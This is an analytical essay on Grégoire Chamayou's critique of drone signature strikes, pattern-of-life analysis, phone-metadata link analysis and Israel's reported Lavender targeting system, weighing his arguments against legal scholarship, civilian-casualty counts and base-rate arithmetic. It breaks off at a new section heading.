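# Grégoire Chamayou on signature strikes, pattern-of-life analysis and data-driven targeting

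## Signature strikes and pattern-of-life analysis

Grégoire Chamayou, a French philosopher who writes about how states track, hunt and kill people, argues that drone programmes often kill people because of how they move, gather and communicate, without anyone in the programme knowing their names. After *Vile Bodies* (2008), on medical experiments, and *Manhunts* (2010), he published *Théorie du drone* in 2013. Janet Lloyd translated it as *A Theory of the Drone* (2015), and it is also sold in English as *Drone Theory*. The book is about the armed drones the United States has used to kill suspected militants in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, and its fifth and sixth chapters examine how the attackers choose whom to kill and where. Chamayou returned to the subject in *Patterns of Life: A Very Short History of Schematic Bodies*, an illustrated essay published on the website The Funambulist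 in December 2014, and *Oceanic enemy* (2015), a short history of the US National Security Agency (NSA) in the journal *Radical Philosophy*.

### Named and unnamed targets

A personality strike ("personal strike" in the English translation) is an attack on a named person whom officials have put on a list. Chamayou opens his fifth chapter with the weekly meeting nicknamed "Terror Tuesday" in Washington. More than a hundred security officials went through suspects' biographies by video link and recommended names, and the president approved each name orally. The criteria were secret, but the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, assured the public that the procedures were "extremely robust". Chamayou paraphrases this as a request to trust officials even when blindfolded.

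In a signature strike, the attackers fire on people whose identity they do not know, because the behaviour they observe matches features they have linked in advance to militants. The word "signature" comes from submarine hunting. In the 1950s, as Chamayou recounts in *Oceanic enemy*, the US Navy laid microphones in the sea, and technicians on the coast learned to pick out the trace of a Soviet submarine among the zigzags on a roll of paper. They called a typical trace a signature. The method worked because an engine necessarily and constantly makes noise. Chamayou thinks that people who had trained on this model during the Cold War made a false analogy when they applied it to political violence, where intentions take many forms and adapt.

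In *Targeted killings and signature strikes* (Geographical Imaginations, 2012), the geographer Derek Gregory dates the practice to early 2008, when President George W. Bush relaxed the rules for attacks in Pakistan's tribal areas. American operators had previously had to confirm a suspected leader's identity before firing. Under the new rules they could hit, for example, a convoy that looked like Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, if they judged the risk to civilians low. Barack Obama objected when the CIA's deputy director first explained the practice to him ("That's not good enough for me"), but he let it continue in Pakistan and authorised it in Yemen in April 2012.

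Chamayou writes that strikes on unknown suspects "appear to constitute the majority of cases". The hedge is sensible, because the government published no count. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller cited two relevant figures when he announced the article that became *One Hell of a Killing Machine* (2013). Reuters had reported in 2010 that of some 500 militants killed by drones since 2008, only 8 per cent were leaders or organisers of the kind the attackers could have identified beforehand. In 2011 a US official said that signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes. Both figures measure deaths rather than strikes, and a missile aimed at a named commander may also kill four guards, which lowers the share of known people among the dead without any signature strike. The figures make a majority likely but do not establish it.

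### How analysts build a pattern of life

Officials told reporters that targeters rely on "pattern of life analysis" to find unnamed militants. The chapter about it is called "Analyse des formes de vie" on the contents page from the French publisher, La Fabrique (2017). The French is a little richer than the English, since a form of life is a way of living and a pattern may be only a shape on a screen.

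Chamayou explains pattern-of-life analysis by applying it to the reader. A drone can circle for hours, and from its video analysts record every place a person visits and when. Most people get up, travel to work and meet their friends on a fairly regular timetable, so these records soon produce a map of habitual places and times. The analysts then overlay the person's contacts on this map. Intercepted calls show whom the person talks to and how often, and the people and places with the most connections stand out as nodes in a network. From all this, the analysts can predict that if it is not raining on Saturday, you will probably go jogging in a certain park at a certain time. They can also detect a break in your habits, so if you take another route today and meet someone in an unusual place, this sets off an alarm.

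Chamayou cites a 2012 conference paper on mapping software that describes the procedure as "the fusion of link analysis and geospatial analysis". Link analysis means mapping people, phones and places as points joined by contacts. Chamayou compares the combination to Facebook, Google Maps and an Outlook calendar layered on a single map.

The chapter moves between two comparisons without distinguishing them. The alarm over a changed route compares a person with their own past. A signature strike compares a stranger with a template of how militants behave, which must come from a source other than the stranger's own record. Breaking a routine is therefore not the same as matching the template, and a man can match it without ever having changed his routine. The 2014 essay directly addresses the search for anomalies, but the argument about signature strikes depends on the match with the template.

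Chamayou says the method stems from activity-based intelligence (ABI), in which "activity becomes an alternative to identity." Analysts used to start with a target, either a name or a known installation, and look for it. Under ABI, they start by recording activity across an area, build large graphs from the records, and then select as targets the points whose position in the graph marks them as threats.

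*Activity-Based Intelligence*, an article in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, reports that US Defense Department officials debated for many months before settling on a definition of ABI. Under that definition, ABI combines several kinds of intelligence to analyse data on activities and transactions, in order to "resolve unknowns, develop object and network knowledge, and drive collection". Analysts tag each item with a place and time when they collect it. They combine sources before studying any of them separately, favour no source over another, and treat an archived record as potentially just as useful as a live one. ABI is meant for enemies who give off only faint and passing signs, whereas the older approach depended on known signatures and on enemies who followed a doctrine.

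Chamayou's account needs some adjusting in light of this article. The article's worked example is the detection of preparations for a chemical attack in Syria, and the last step in the definition is to point more sensors at whatever has turned up. Chamayou adds a step when he writes that a thick enough file on someone "will constitute a death warrant". He has grounds for adding it, since officials said openly that pattern-of-life evidence was used to target people, but it is not part of the definition. The book's chronology is also doubtful. Chamayou's *Patterns of Life* dates the ABI doctrine to 2010, two years after signature strikes began, so the strikes can hardly stem from it. His *Oceanic enemy* gives a more plausible order, in which US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan first worked out how to combine drone video with phone interception, and the agencies then generalised the method into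 a doctrine.

### The shadow of the dog

Officials told the press that these methods make targeting selective. For Chamayou the whole difficulty, "at once epistemological and political", lies in the claim to convert probable signs into a legitimate target. His argument can stand as two premises and a conclusion:

1. The observer has only a schema, a simplified form such as an outline, a path, a gathering or a web of contacts.
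2. One schema fits many different realities.
3. So a match between a schema and a signature cannot by itself turn probable signs into a legitimate target.

Chamayou supports the first premise mostly by pointing to how little a drone's camera shows. "You can only see so much from 20,000 feet," a former CIA officer admitted. In April 2011, American drones failed to distinguish two Marines in full battle equipment from insurgents. Chamayou also repeats a Washington joke that when the CIA sees three men doing jumping jacks, it thinks it has found a terrorist training camp.

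The obvious reply to such evidence is to promise better cameras and sensors, and *Droning On*, a review in The New Inquiry, predicts that the drone's defenders will do so. The review was discussing other parts of the book, on hacking and the blast radius of missiles, but the point also applies to the two Marines. It applies much less to the second premise, which Chamayou illustrates with a shadow that looks like a huge dog. Someone who sees only the shadow cannot tell whether it was cast by a dog or by a pair of hands in front of a lamp. A sharper shadow would not help, because hands can cast a sharp one too. Similarly, a perfect image of men sitting in a circle would not show what they had met to discuss.

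The conclusion depends on the words "by itself". Chamayou sometimes goes further and says that no quantity of indications can be converted into quality, but this does not follow from his premises. Several signs can establish what one cannot if they come from different angles. A second lamp, placed elsewhere, would usually show whether the object casting the shadow was a dog. The problem with drone targeting, according to Gregory's reading of the chapter in *Theory of the drone 3* (Geographical Imaginations), is that the extra signs are often of the same kind as the first. Analysts supplement distant video with phone records, which are equally distant, and the danger of "mistaking form for substance" may grow.

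The premises also do not show how often a match is wrong, which depends on how many innocent things in a given place fit the same schema. An armed gathering is strong evidence of militancy where only militants gather in armed groups, but weak evidence where village elders do so too, however clearly the operators see it.

### Datta Khel, 17 March 2011

Chamayou's main example comes from the second kind of place. On 17 March 2011, a US drone fired on a group of men in Datta Khel, in North Waziristan, Pakistan. A US official later said the attackers had seen a large group of heavily armed men, some of them "clearly connected to Al Qaeda", all of whom "acted in a manner consistent with A.Q.-linked militants".

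The men were holding a jirga, a formal assembly that settles local disputes, to resolve one between two contractors who mined chromite in the nearby hills. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, has gathered testimony that tribal leaders, government officials and local policemen sat in two large circles about twelve feet apart, in or beside a bus depot. At about 10.45 in the morning a missile struck one circle. Several more followed, and at least one hit the other circle. The Pakistani army had known of the meeting for ten days. Forensic Architecture's *Drone Strikes on a Jirga in Datta Khel* (2013), a reconstruction from witness statements and satellite images, reports that this was the meeting's second day. It concludes that the drones overhead must have observed the jirga on the first day too, but cannot explain why the attack came only on the second.

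The CIA continued to deny that any civilian had died, and one American official told the *New York Times*, "These people weren't gathering for a bake sale." According to Long War Journal's *US Predators strike again in al Qaeda stronghold of Datta Khel* (2011), the governor of the neighbouring province condemned the killing of elders and tribal police. Pakistan's president, prime minister and army chief also condemned the attack.

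Chamayou puts the toll at 19 to 30 civilians. Other counts come from Taliban sources who spoke to the *Express Tribune*, from the Associated Press, which did extensive field research, and from Pakistani officials, including Brigadier Abdullah Dogar, then the army's commander in Waziristan.

| Source | Dead | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Chamayou | 19 to 30 civilians | No figure for militants |
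| Taliban sources, 2011 | 26 | 12 Taliban members |
| US officials, 2012 | About half the villagers' figure | Militants only |
| Associated Press, 2012 | 42 coffins, according to a local farmer | Four of those attending appeared to be Taliban |
| Brigadier Dogar, 2012 | 42 | "Mostly innocent"; perhaps one or two Taliban present |
| Local authority's internal record, published 2014 | 41 | Feared to be all local tribesmen |
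| Forensic Architecture, 2013 | At least 43 | Civilians |
| Airwars, updated 2026 | Up to 50 | Possibly all civilians; 33 victims named |

Chamayou's range now looks low. The Pakistani and field-based counts are just above forty, though they are not wholly independent, since several rely on accounts from the same villagers. Even by the Taliban's figures, fourteen of the dead were not members of the movement.

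The CIA may have counted no civilians at Datta Khel because of a rule that Heller quotes from the *New York Times* in *Signature Strikes* (Opinio Juris, 2012). Several administration officials said that the government counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their death. Under such a rule, almost everyone at a meeting of village elders would count as a combatant. It is not publicly known whether the CIA applied the rule to Datta Khel. In 2014 Ben Emmerson, the UN Special Rapporteur on counter-terrorism, included the strike among thirty that he examined in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur*. According to Airwars, he told the Human Rights Council that the states responsible had a continuing legal duty to disclose what their own inquiries had found or explain why they had held none.

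The case supports the second premise about as well as a single case can. The observed form fitted a militant gathering and a jirga equally, and the facts that would have distinguished them, such as the army's knowledge of the meeting, were not visible. But it is a less pure example than Chamayou suggests. The strike came the day after Pakistan released Raymond Davis, a CIA contractor who had killed two men in Lahore. One US official reportedly called it retaliation for his imprisonment, and the US ambassador is said to have tried to stop it and been overruled by the head of the CIA. If so, some of the blame lies with a decision to fire despite doubt. Officials also claimed to have recognised some of the men as connected to al-Qaeda, which would mean the strike was based partly on association with suspects and only partly on an anonymous pattern.

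### What officials and lawyers reply

Officials reject the first premise and say they have far more than a glimpse. "You can track individuals and—patiently and carefully—build up a picture," a counterterrorism official said, and another described the dead as people whose actions over time had made the threat obvious. They have a point, since analysts who follow a man for three weeks to weapons stores and training sites see more than an outline. Yet long watching helps only if the watchers are ready to give up their first guess. In Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, in 2010, a drone crew followed three vehicles for about three hours. As Gregory tells it in Geographical Imaginations, the crew took cylindrical objects for rifles, adolescents for "military-aged males" and prayer for a sign of the Taliban. The crew watched for far less than three weeks, but it took each further observation as confirmation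 of the first. Helicopters then attacked, and at least 23 people died. The crew recognised women and children among the victims only after the smoke had cleared.

Another reply grants both premises but denies that they matter to how the law requires targets to be chosen, because soldiers have always lawfully fired at enemy soldiers whose names they did not know. This is correct, and it shows that anonymity alone does not make a signature strike wrong. But it does not defeat Chamayou's argument, since a uniform is also a schema, but one that few civilians fit. The question is whether a given pattern of behaviour can distinguish combatants from civilians as a uniform does.

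The same surveillance can also spare people. A UN Special Rapporteur's report in the International Committee of the Red Cross casebook describes drones' ability to loiter and gather intelligence before a strike, together with precision-guided weapons, as "a positive advantage from a humanitarian law perspective". This reply is compatible with both premises. A sign too ambiguous to justify firing may be enough to justify holding fire, as when a shape might be a child. One can therefore accept everything Chamayou says about schemas and still want drones to watch, under a rule that doubt stops the attack. The precision of the weapons doesn't help with choosing the target, since a missile that leaves the next room untouched can still kill the wrong man. *Drone Theory*, a review in Gulf News, quotes Chamayou's distinction between the technical precision of a weapon and "its capacity to discriminate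 in the choice of targets".

Gregory notes that Chamayou's chapter passes over the law, and he sends readers to Heller for it. Heller's view is that a state must justify two things separately, its use of force on another state's territory and the killing of the individual. For the killing, the law of war applies inside an armed conflict and human rights law outside one. Human rights law is much stricter, and Heller thinks that most signature strikes that the law of war permits would violate it. (Where a conflict begins and ends is a dispute of its own.)

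For strikes under the law of war, he sets two tests, which UCLA International Institute (2013) summarised from a lecture on the article. A strike is lawful only if the signature is legally sufficient to make the person a lawful target and there was enough evidence that the person was doing what the signature describes. The tests correspond fairly closely to Chamayou's premises. The legal test concerns how many different realities a signature covers, and the evidential test concerns how much the observer can make out.

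In the lecture, Heller discussed six of the roughly fourteen signatures that the United States had reportedly used. Two of the six can be lawful. One is transporting weapons, which does not include merely carrying a gun, as nearly every man in Yemen does. The other is a known al-Qaeda compound, but if its main use is civilian, attackers may hit it only while it is in military use. The second premise is much weaker for these two signatures, because they describe something that makes a person or a building a lawful target, whoever the person is.

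Three others, in his view, are never lawful:

- men of military age in an area of known terrorist activity
- people who "consort" with known militants
- groups of armed men travelling in trucks in areas under al-Qaeda's control

Like Chamayou's shadows, each of these signatures fits a great many civilians. Whether the sixth signature, "facilitating" terrorism, is lawful depends on what the United States means by "facilitating". Someone would be a lawful target for guiding an armed group, gathering military intelligence for it in enemy territory or bringing it ammunition during fighting, but not for recruiting, making propaganda, raising money or giving fighters food and a bed.

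The public defence of the Datta Khel strike is weak by these criteria. It is not enough that the men were armed or that they associated with militants. If some of them were members of al-Qaeda's fighting forces, an attacker could lawfully have targeted those men, but would have had to weigh the foreseeable deaths of the others against the military gain.

The law of war presumes that a person is a civilian, and Heller doubts that the United States demanded enough evidence to rebut the presumption. He argues that analysts can confirm that someone belongs to an armed group only by following that person over time, using intercepted communications and human informants. But signature strikes mostly killed low- and middle-ranking men on whom no agency was likely to spend such effort. The most controversial strikes took place in Pakistan's tribal areas and parts of Yemen, where intercepts and informants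 were hardest to get.

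## Inferring membership from phone data and algorithms

Where intelligence agencies have few informants, they often rely on phone data to decide who belongs to an armed group. They can use metadata, the record of which number contacted which, when and from where, without hearing the calls. In link analysis, analysts search this record for phones with many links to people they already suspect.

### Counting contacts

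Chamayou takes his objection to this method from the journalist Gareth Porter, who wrote in 2011 about how US forces in Afghanistan chose people for the Joint Prioritized Effects List, their kill-or-capture list. According to Porter, analysts counted calls and visits to people on the list and to others in touch with them. A count cannot show whether a man called a commander to arrange an ambush, to sell him a car or because they are cousins. Yet if phone records showed several links to listed numbers, the military was likely to add the caller to the list as well. Calls to him would then count as links too, so a civilian who knew many people could end up on the list without having done anything.

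In *Oceanic enemy*, Chamayou quotes a calculation by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US federal watchdog, that shows how fast a search through contacts can spread. In what the NSA calls contact chaining, an analyst starts with one number, the "seed", and collects its contacts, then their contacts, then the contacts of those. If every phone has 75 contacts that are new to the chain, the first step reaches 75 numbers, the second 75 × 75 = 5,625, and the third 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875.

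The board was writing about searches of American phone records, and its total counts the people whose records an analyst could retrieve, a far larger group than anyone would suspect. The total is also a maximum, because people share contacts. In an Afghan district where families and neighbours all ring one another, the chain would reach far fewer phones, but those phones would have more links between them, which increases suspicion under the rule Porter describes.

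Porter's objection is decisive only against counting on its own. An analyst who listens to a call learns something about the relationship, and an informant may know much more. Chamayou himself notes that contact graphs had always been "investigative" tools and not "evidentiary" ones. A tool for choosing whom to investigate next can be useful even if it is often wrong, provided that someone then investigates. In Iraq the military left less and less time for this. The special operations command under General Stanley McChrystal went from 18 raids a month in August 2004 to 300 a month in 2006. Phones from one raid supplied targets for the next, sometimes "people we didn't even know existed at the beginning of the night".

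### The Takhar strike

Chamayou cites an air strike in Takhar province, northern Afghanistan, on 2 September 2010 as an example of what can go wrong. It killed Zabet Amanullah, who was campaigning in an election, and nine other people. ISAF, the NATO-led force there, said it had killed Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of the province, and that Amin also belonged to the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan.

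Clark (2011), in *The Takhar attack*, reconstructed the events from interviews with survivors, witnesses, police, Afghan officials and senior officers of the special forces unit responsible. Amanullah had been a Taliban commander but laid down his arms in 2001. Amin was alive in Pakistan, where he gave an interview. The military still maintained that Amin and Amanullah were one man and that it had killed the right person. Clark calls the evidence to the contrary overwhelming.

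The analysts had worked from SIM card data, intercepted calls and graphs of social networks. Soldiers told Clark that "they were not tracking the name, but targeting the telephones". Clark mainly criticizes them for acting on this data with virtually no human intelligence. Amanullah was taking part in an election campaign, so plenty of people in the province could presumably have identified him.

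The Takhar attack targeted a named man on a list, so it was not a signature strike. It also differed somewhat from the error Porter describes, although Derek Gregory writes in Geographical Imaginations that this is "exactly what happened". In Porter's account, a civilian comes under suspicion because of the people he talks to. On Clark's evidence, the military attached one man's identity to another man's phone, a mistake that could happen even if it had understood every relationship in the network correctly. Porter's objection fits the other nine deaths better. An officer told Clark, "If we decide he's a bad person, the people with him are also bad." Clark asks the military's lawyers to clarify whether being near a listed target is enough to turn a presumed civilian into an assumed combatant.

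A man who lost five relatives in the strike went to court in London over the alleged role of Britain's Serious Organised Crime Agency in drawing up the list. A judge refused to let the case go forward to judicial review, according to the Afghanistan Analysts Network.

### Submarines and terrorists

Link analysis must start from a known suspect. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American planners also hoped to find terrorists not yet under suspicion by searching everyone's records for a pattern. *Oceanic enemy* traces this hope to the submarine hunters of the 1950s through Admiral John Poindexter, who had begun his career in a naval unit that tracked Soviet submarines. In August 2002 Poindexter presented Total Information Awareness, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He said the task was "somewhat analogous" to finding submarines in an ocean of noise, and that terrorists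 "will leave signatures in this information space".

Poindexter planned to have a team imagine possible attacks and work out which transactions each would require. Computers would then search bank, phone and government records for that combination. In the worked example, the algorithm flags two men, Bill and Ted, who share an address, hire a truck, go to a sensitive location and buy ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser also used in home-made bombs. At a congressional hearing in 2003, a sceptical expert, Paul Rosenzweig, pointed out that most farmers in Nebraska would fit this profile, since they too live together on a farm, rent trucks and buy fertiliser.

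Rosenzweig's farmers illustrate the point vividly, but he left out the visit to a sensitive location, which would rule out many of them. A signature with four parts fits fewer innocent people than one with three, and a designer can always add a fifth, but each added part also makes the signature fit fewer attackers. Bill and Ted, for example, could avoid the alarm by living apart.

Chamayou's deeper objection starts from an official definition of terrorism as illegal violence, or the threat of it, meant to produce fear for political ends. The definition specifies an intention but no particular method, and he asks what algorithm could detect that intention when "there are a million and one ways to want to terrorize". A submarine, by contrast, can be detected by its engine noise regardless of what its captain intends.

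Chamayou's claim that terrorist signatures do not exist is too strong. Poindexter could have replied that his programme needed to detect only preparations, and that for any one method of attack, some preparations are nearly as unavoidable as a submarine's engine noise. Anyone who builds a fertiliser bomb, for example, has to get fertiliser. But a group that learns that the police are watching fertiliser sales can switch to something else, which a submarine cannot do with its engine. The planners could therefore have had signatures only for attacks they had already thought of, and each signature would also have matched some innocent people.

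### Rare militants and false alarms

The number of innocent people such a system would flag depends above all on how rare terrorists are. Chamayou writes that the false leads would number in the millions, citing a 2006 calculation by the security expert Bruce Schneier. Schneier assumed that Americans produce a trillion calls, purchases, emails and other events a year, and that a system wrongly flags one in a hundred. That makes 10 billion false alarms a year, or 27 million a day. But Schneier was counting single events, and a real system would combine many of them before flagging a person.

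The same difficulty arises with people instead of events. In an invented population of 1,000,000 that includes 1,000 militants, a test flags 90 per cent of the militants and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militants | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Others | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,890 people flagged, 900, or about 8 per cent, are militants. The test flags only a small share of civilians, but there are 999 civilians for every militant, so it still flags far more civilians than militants.

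The designers of Total Information Awareness knew about this problem and borrowed a solution from medicine. Doctors who screen for a rare disease often begin with people who have a family history of it. Chamayou explains that some of Poindexter's collaborators similarly proposed combining two searches, one for people with certain properties and one for people connected to a known suspect.

The arithmetic supports them if the test still wrongly flags only 1 per cent of non-militants. Suppose, to continue the invented example, that 20,000 people have some connection to known militants and that 800 of the 1,000 militants are among them. The same test flags 720 militants and 192 others in this group, so 79 per cent of those flagged are militants. But a militant's brothers and neighbours are likely to resemble him in whom they call and where they go. If the test wrongly flags 10 per cent of the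 non-militants in the group, there are 1,920 false alarms and the share of militants among those flagged falls to 27 per cent.

Chamayou gives two answers of his own, the first of which is political. He argues that in America at the time, "populations at risk" would in practice have meant ethnic groups, since a search for people in regular contact with the Near and Middle East picks out Arab Americans without mentioning ethnicity. Even if the method is accurate, any remaining false alarms fall almost entirely on one minority, most of whom have done nothing except keep in touch with their relatives.

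The second answer is tactical, and the designers themselves admitted it. A terrorist can stop calling other terrorists, or make irrelevant calls to create noise. If 900 of the 1,000 militants evade detection this way, leaving only 100 among the 20,000, the test with its original 1 per cent error finds 90 militants, misses the other 910 and flags 199 people who are not militants. Chamayou concludes that such systems could be used only against people whose activities are private or discreet without being truly clandestine. That overstates the limit, because many militants are careless, but the careless ones are unlikely to be the most dangerous.

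The results of the NSA's mass collection of American phone data give some support to his pessimism. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, first credited its surveillance programmes with stopping dozens of plots, then admitted that the phone records had stopped one or perhaps two. Chamayou counts one case in more than ten years, that of a man in San Diego who had sent $8,500 to a Somali militant group.

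### Lavender

The Israeli military has reportedly applied a similar method to almost an entire population. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war in Gaza. They described a system, Lavender, that uses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to score nearly all of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be active in the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system identifies features that known members share and searches for them in everyone else's data. People who score above a threshold become potential targets.

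The exact inputs are less certain than the scoring. The best list comes from a book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The book describes a "target machine" of this kind but does not name Lavender. Its examples of inputs include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often, as well as photos, phone contacts and social media connections.

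At its peak the system marked 37,000 people as potential targets. This is not the number of people attacked, and it changed with the score threshold. One officer said that on days when they ran short of targets, they attacked people with lower scores.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that it had identified 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to make sure it was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. At that rate, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. This check could not detect civilian men whom Lavender had marked by mistake.

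The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied this account in a reply to *The Guardian*. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers may attack. The IDF said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) recounts that Israel has also compared the system to a glorified Excel sheet.

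One part of this denial is more convincing than the other. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He did not name Lavender, but the lecture is hard to reconcile with the claim that the army uses no AI of this kind. The part about directives is harder to refute, because a directive can require an independent examination that officers under pressure do not carry out. RUSI, a British defence think tank, concluded in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that nobody can fully check the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

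### How good is 90 per cent?

The reported error rate of 10 per cent is the share of marked people who were not militants, whereas the 1 per cent in the invented example was the share of civilians whom the test wrongly flagged. If 10 per cent of the 37,000 people marked were not militants, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people, less than 0.2 per cent of Gaza's civilians. On these figures Lavender did far better than the invented test, where 92 per cent of the people flagged were innocent. One reason is that militants were much more common in Gaza than the one in a thousand assumed in the example.

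But there are good reasons to doubt the figure. The sample measured "affiliation with Hamas", and Hamas was also Gaza's government. A source who had worked with the team that trained the system said its training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct hits. And a sample taken at one threshold is weak evidence of accuracy at a lower one. When officers widened the definition of an operative, B. said, the machine "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers".

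*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (September 2026), an interview published by netzpolitik.org, adds a technical reason. The computer scientist Rainer Rehak says that Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which the system learns from a few confirmed militants and treats everyone else as unknown. Without confirmed civilians in the data, its designers cannot directly measure how often it flags civilians. They have to estimate the rate by assuming how many militants there are, or check by hand. The known militants may also be unrepresentative, since they are the ones Israeli intelligence had already noticed. A senior officer told Abraham that before the war Israel did not routinely track junior operatives, the people Lavender was supposed to find.

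Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Two years later, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks in Geneva, the organisation warned that armed forces were adopting AI faster than they could test it and were testing it on the battlefield instead. The reported check on Lavender fits this description, because the army carried it out during the war and on people it was already preparing to attack.

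### Known names, inferred status

Chamayou wrote about signature strikes roughly a decade before Lavender became public, so any application of his argument to it is not his own. Lavender does not fit the definition of a signature strike. The Lieber Institute notes that it reportedly supplies the phone numbers and home addresses of the people it marks, so the attackers know whom they are aiming at but infer that the person is a militant.

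The argument that one schema fits many realities applies almost unchanged to Lavender. Porter could have predicted all of the errors that Abraham's sources described. The sources said that Lavender wrongly marked police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because their communication patterns resembled those of militants.

The submarine argument applies less well here. The machine derives the signature from known members, so nobody has to imagine it in advance, as Poindexter's team did for Bill and Ted. Membership of an armed wing is also more regular than an intention to terrorise, since members need to contact their commanders and comrades. But it isn't always clear who counts as a member. One source asked whether a man who helps Hamas "with all sorts of things" but draws no salary is an operative.

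Chamayou expected careful militants to escape surveillance by changing their habits, but a system that treats a new phone every few months as suspicious turns one such precaution into a sign of guilt. That might work in peacetime, but in war, one source said, "Palestinians change phones all the time", because they lose them or give them to relatives.

The error of Takhar also recurred with Lavender. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", whom the army then bombed at home with his family. In such cases the attackers had a name and an address, but the name belonged to someone other than the man they bombed. Listening for a male voice for twenty seconds would not reveal the mistake.

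The comparison shows that Chamayou is wrong to say flatly that quantity cannot be converted into quality. An army can test an inference from many weak signs against a sample of known cases, and if it is right in 90 per cent of them, the signs are evidence of membership. That evidence may not be enough to justify killing a particular man. One source said that "mistakes were treated statistically," but an officer cannot tell from a general success rate which tenth of the list is wrong.

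More recent criticism puts less weight on such mistakes. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the main danger was the pace. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014, and when officers approve targets in seconds, a human signature reveals little about who is dying or why. His claim that AI made the killing possible is harder to establish. Ben Daniel himself reports that two days into the war Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. When the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, Netanyahu said, "I don't care about targets", and told him to bring down buildings. Netanyahu's government might have bombed on a similar scale without Lavender, though the bombing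 would have looked less legal.

In either case, many of the deaths had nothing to do with mistaken status. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and the officers usually attacked these men at home. The military denies this too, and says that it assesses the expected harm of every strike individually. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, an article about their documentary film, add that in many cases the target was not in the house. They interviewed 24 soldiers, but had already used some of the testimony in earlier reports for +972, so the film is only partly independent confirmation. Chamayou's objection to inferring membership does not cover these deaths, since a strike on a correctly identified militant at home also kills his family.

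## Schematic bodies and the search for anomalies

Signature strikes and Lavender both select targets by their resemblance to known militants. In *Patterns of Life*, Chamayou describes the reverse method, in which a computer learns how most people move and picks out whoever moves differently. He leads up to it with a history of two centuries of devices for recording movement, in twelve short numbered passages with pictures.

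### Drawing a life as a line

The first picture is a map of Paris on which the sociologist Paul-Henry Chombart de Lauwe drew every journey that a student in the 16th arrondissement made in one year. The lines form a small triangle between her home, the School of Political Sciences and her piano teacher. The Situationist writer Guy Debord described the map in 1956, outraged that anyone's life could be "so pathetically limited". He thought such maps would help people develop the *dérive*, or drift, a walk through the city that breaks with habitual routes.

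The map shows the paths the student took but not what the student looked like. Chamayou calls a person represented this way a schematic body. He contrasts the map with the silhouette portraits of the late eighteenth century, whose makers claimed to read character from the outline of a head.

In the 1910s the efficiency engineers Frank and Lillian Gilbreth fixed small electric bulbs to workers' hands and took long-exposure photographs of them at work. The photographs showed the hand's path as bright loops and the worker as little more than a blur. The Gilbreths compared the loops of several people doing the same job, looked for the most efficient path and made it the standard. Unlike Debord, who used a traced routine to attack routine, they wanted to impose one, and they used a wire model of the path to teach it.

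Half a century later, American ethologists attached radio transmitters to cottontail rabbits and white-tailed deer to find out where the animals went, and wrote a program that turned the signals into maps. In 1964 two Harvard psychologists, the twins Ralph and Robert Schwitzgebel, developed a similar device for the human wrist and tested it on "young delinquents". If the device registered risky behaviour, someone could locate the wearer and intervene before anything happened. Of all the essay's early cases, this comes closest to the logic of a pre-emptive strike, although the Schwitzgebels hoped to supervise people in the open instead of imprisoning them.

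The Swedish geographer Torsten Hägerstrand made the traced path the basic unit of a method called time-geography. His diagrams lay a map flat and use height for time. A person who stays at home appears as a vertical line, and one who walks to work as a sloping line, which is steeper the slower the walk. When two people meet, their lines touch. A planner could use the diagrams to check, for example, whether a parent had time to reach the nursery, the office and the shops in one day. Most early users were planners of this kind, often with reformist aims.

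Chamayou thinks that military analysts have adopted the postulate that a life is a path through space and time, and he quotes Derek Gregory's description of their work as "a weaponized time-geography". The path is useful to them because they can attach to it anything that has a place and a time, such as an intercepted call. To illustrate this, Chamayou reproduces a map on which an amateur runner plotted his heartbeat along his routes through a city.

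This account of a body reduced to its path fits phone records better than drone video. The crew that watched the three vehicles in Uruzgan saw human figures as well as routes, and its worst mistakes were about the figures' ages and what they were holding.

### Individuals, dividuals and targets

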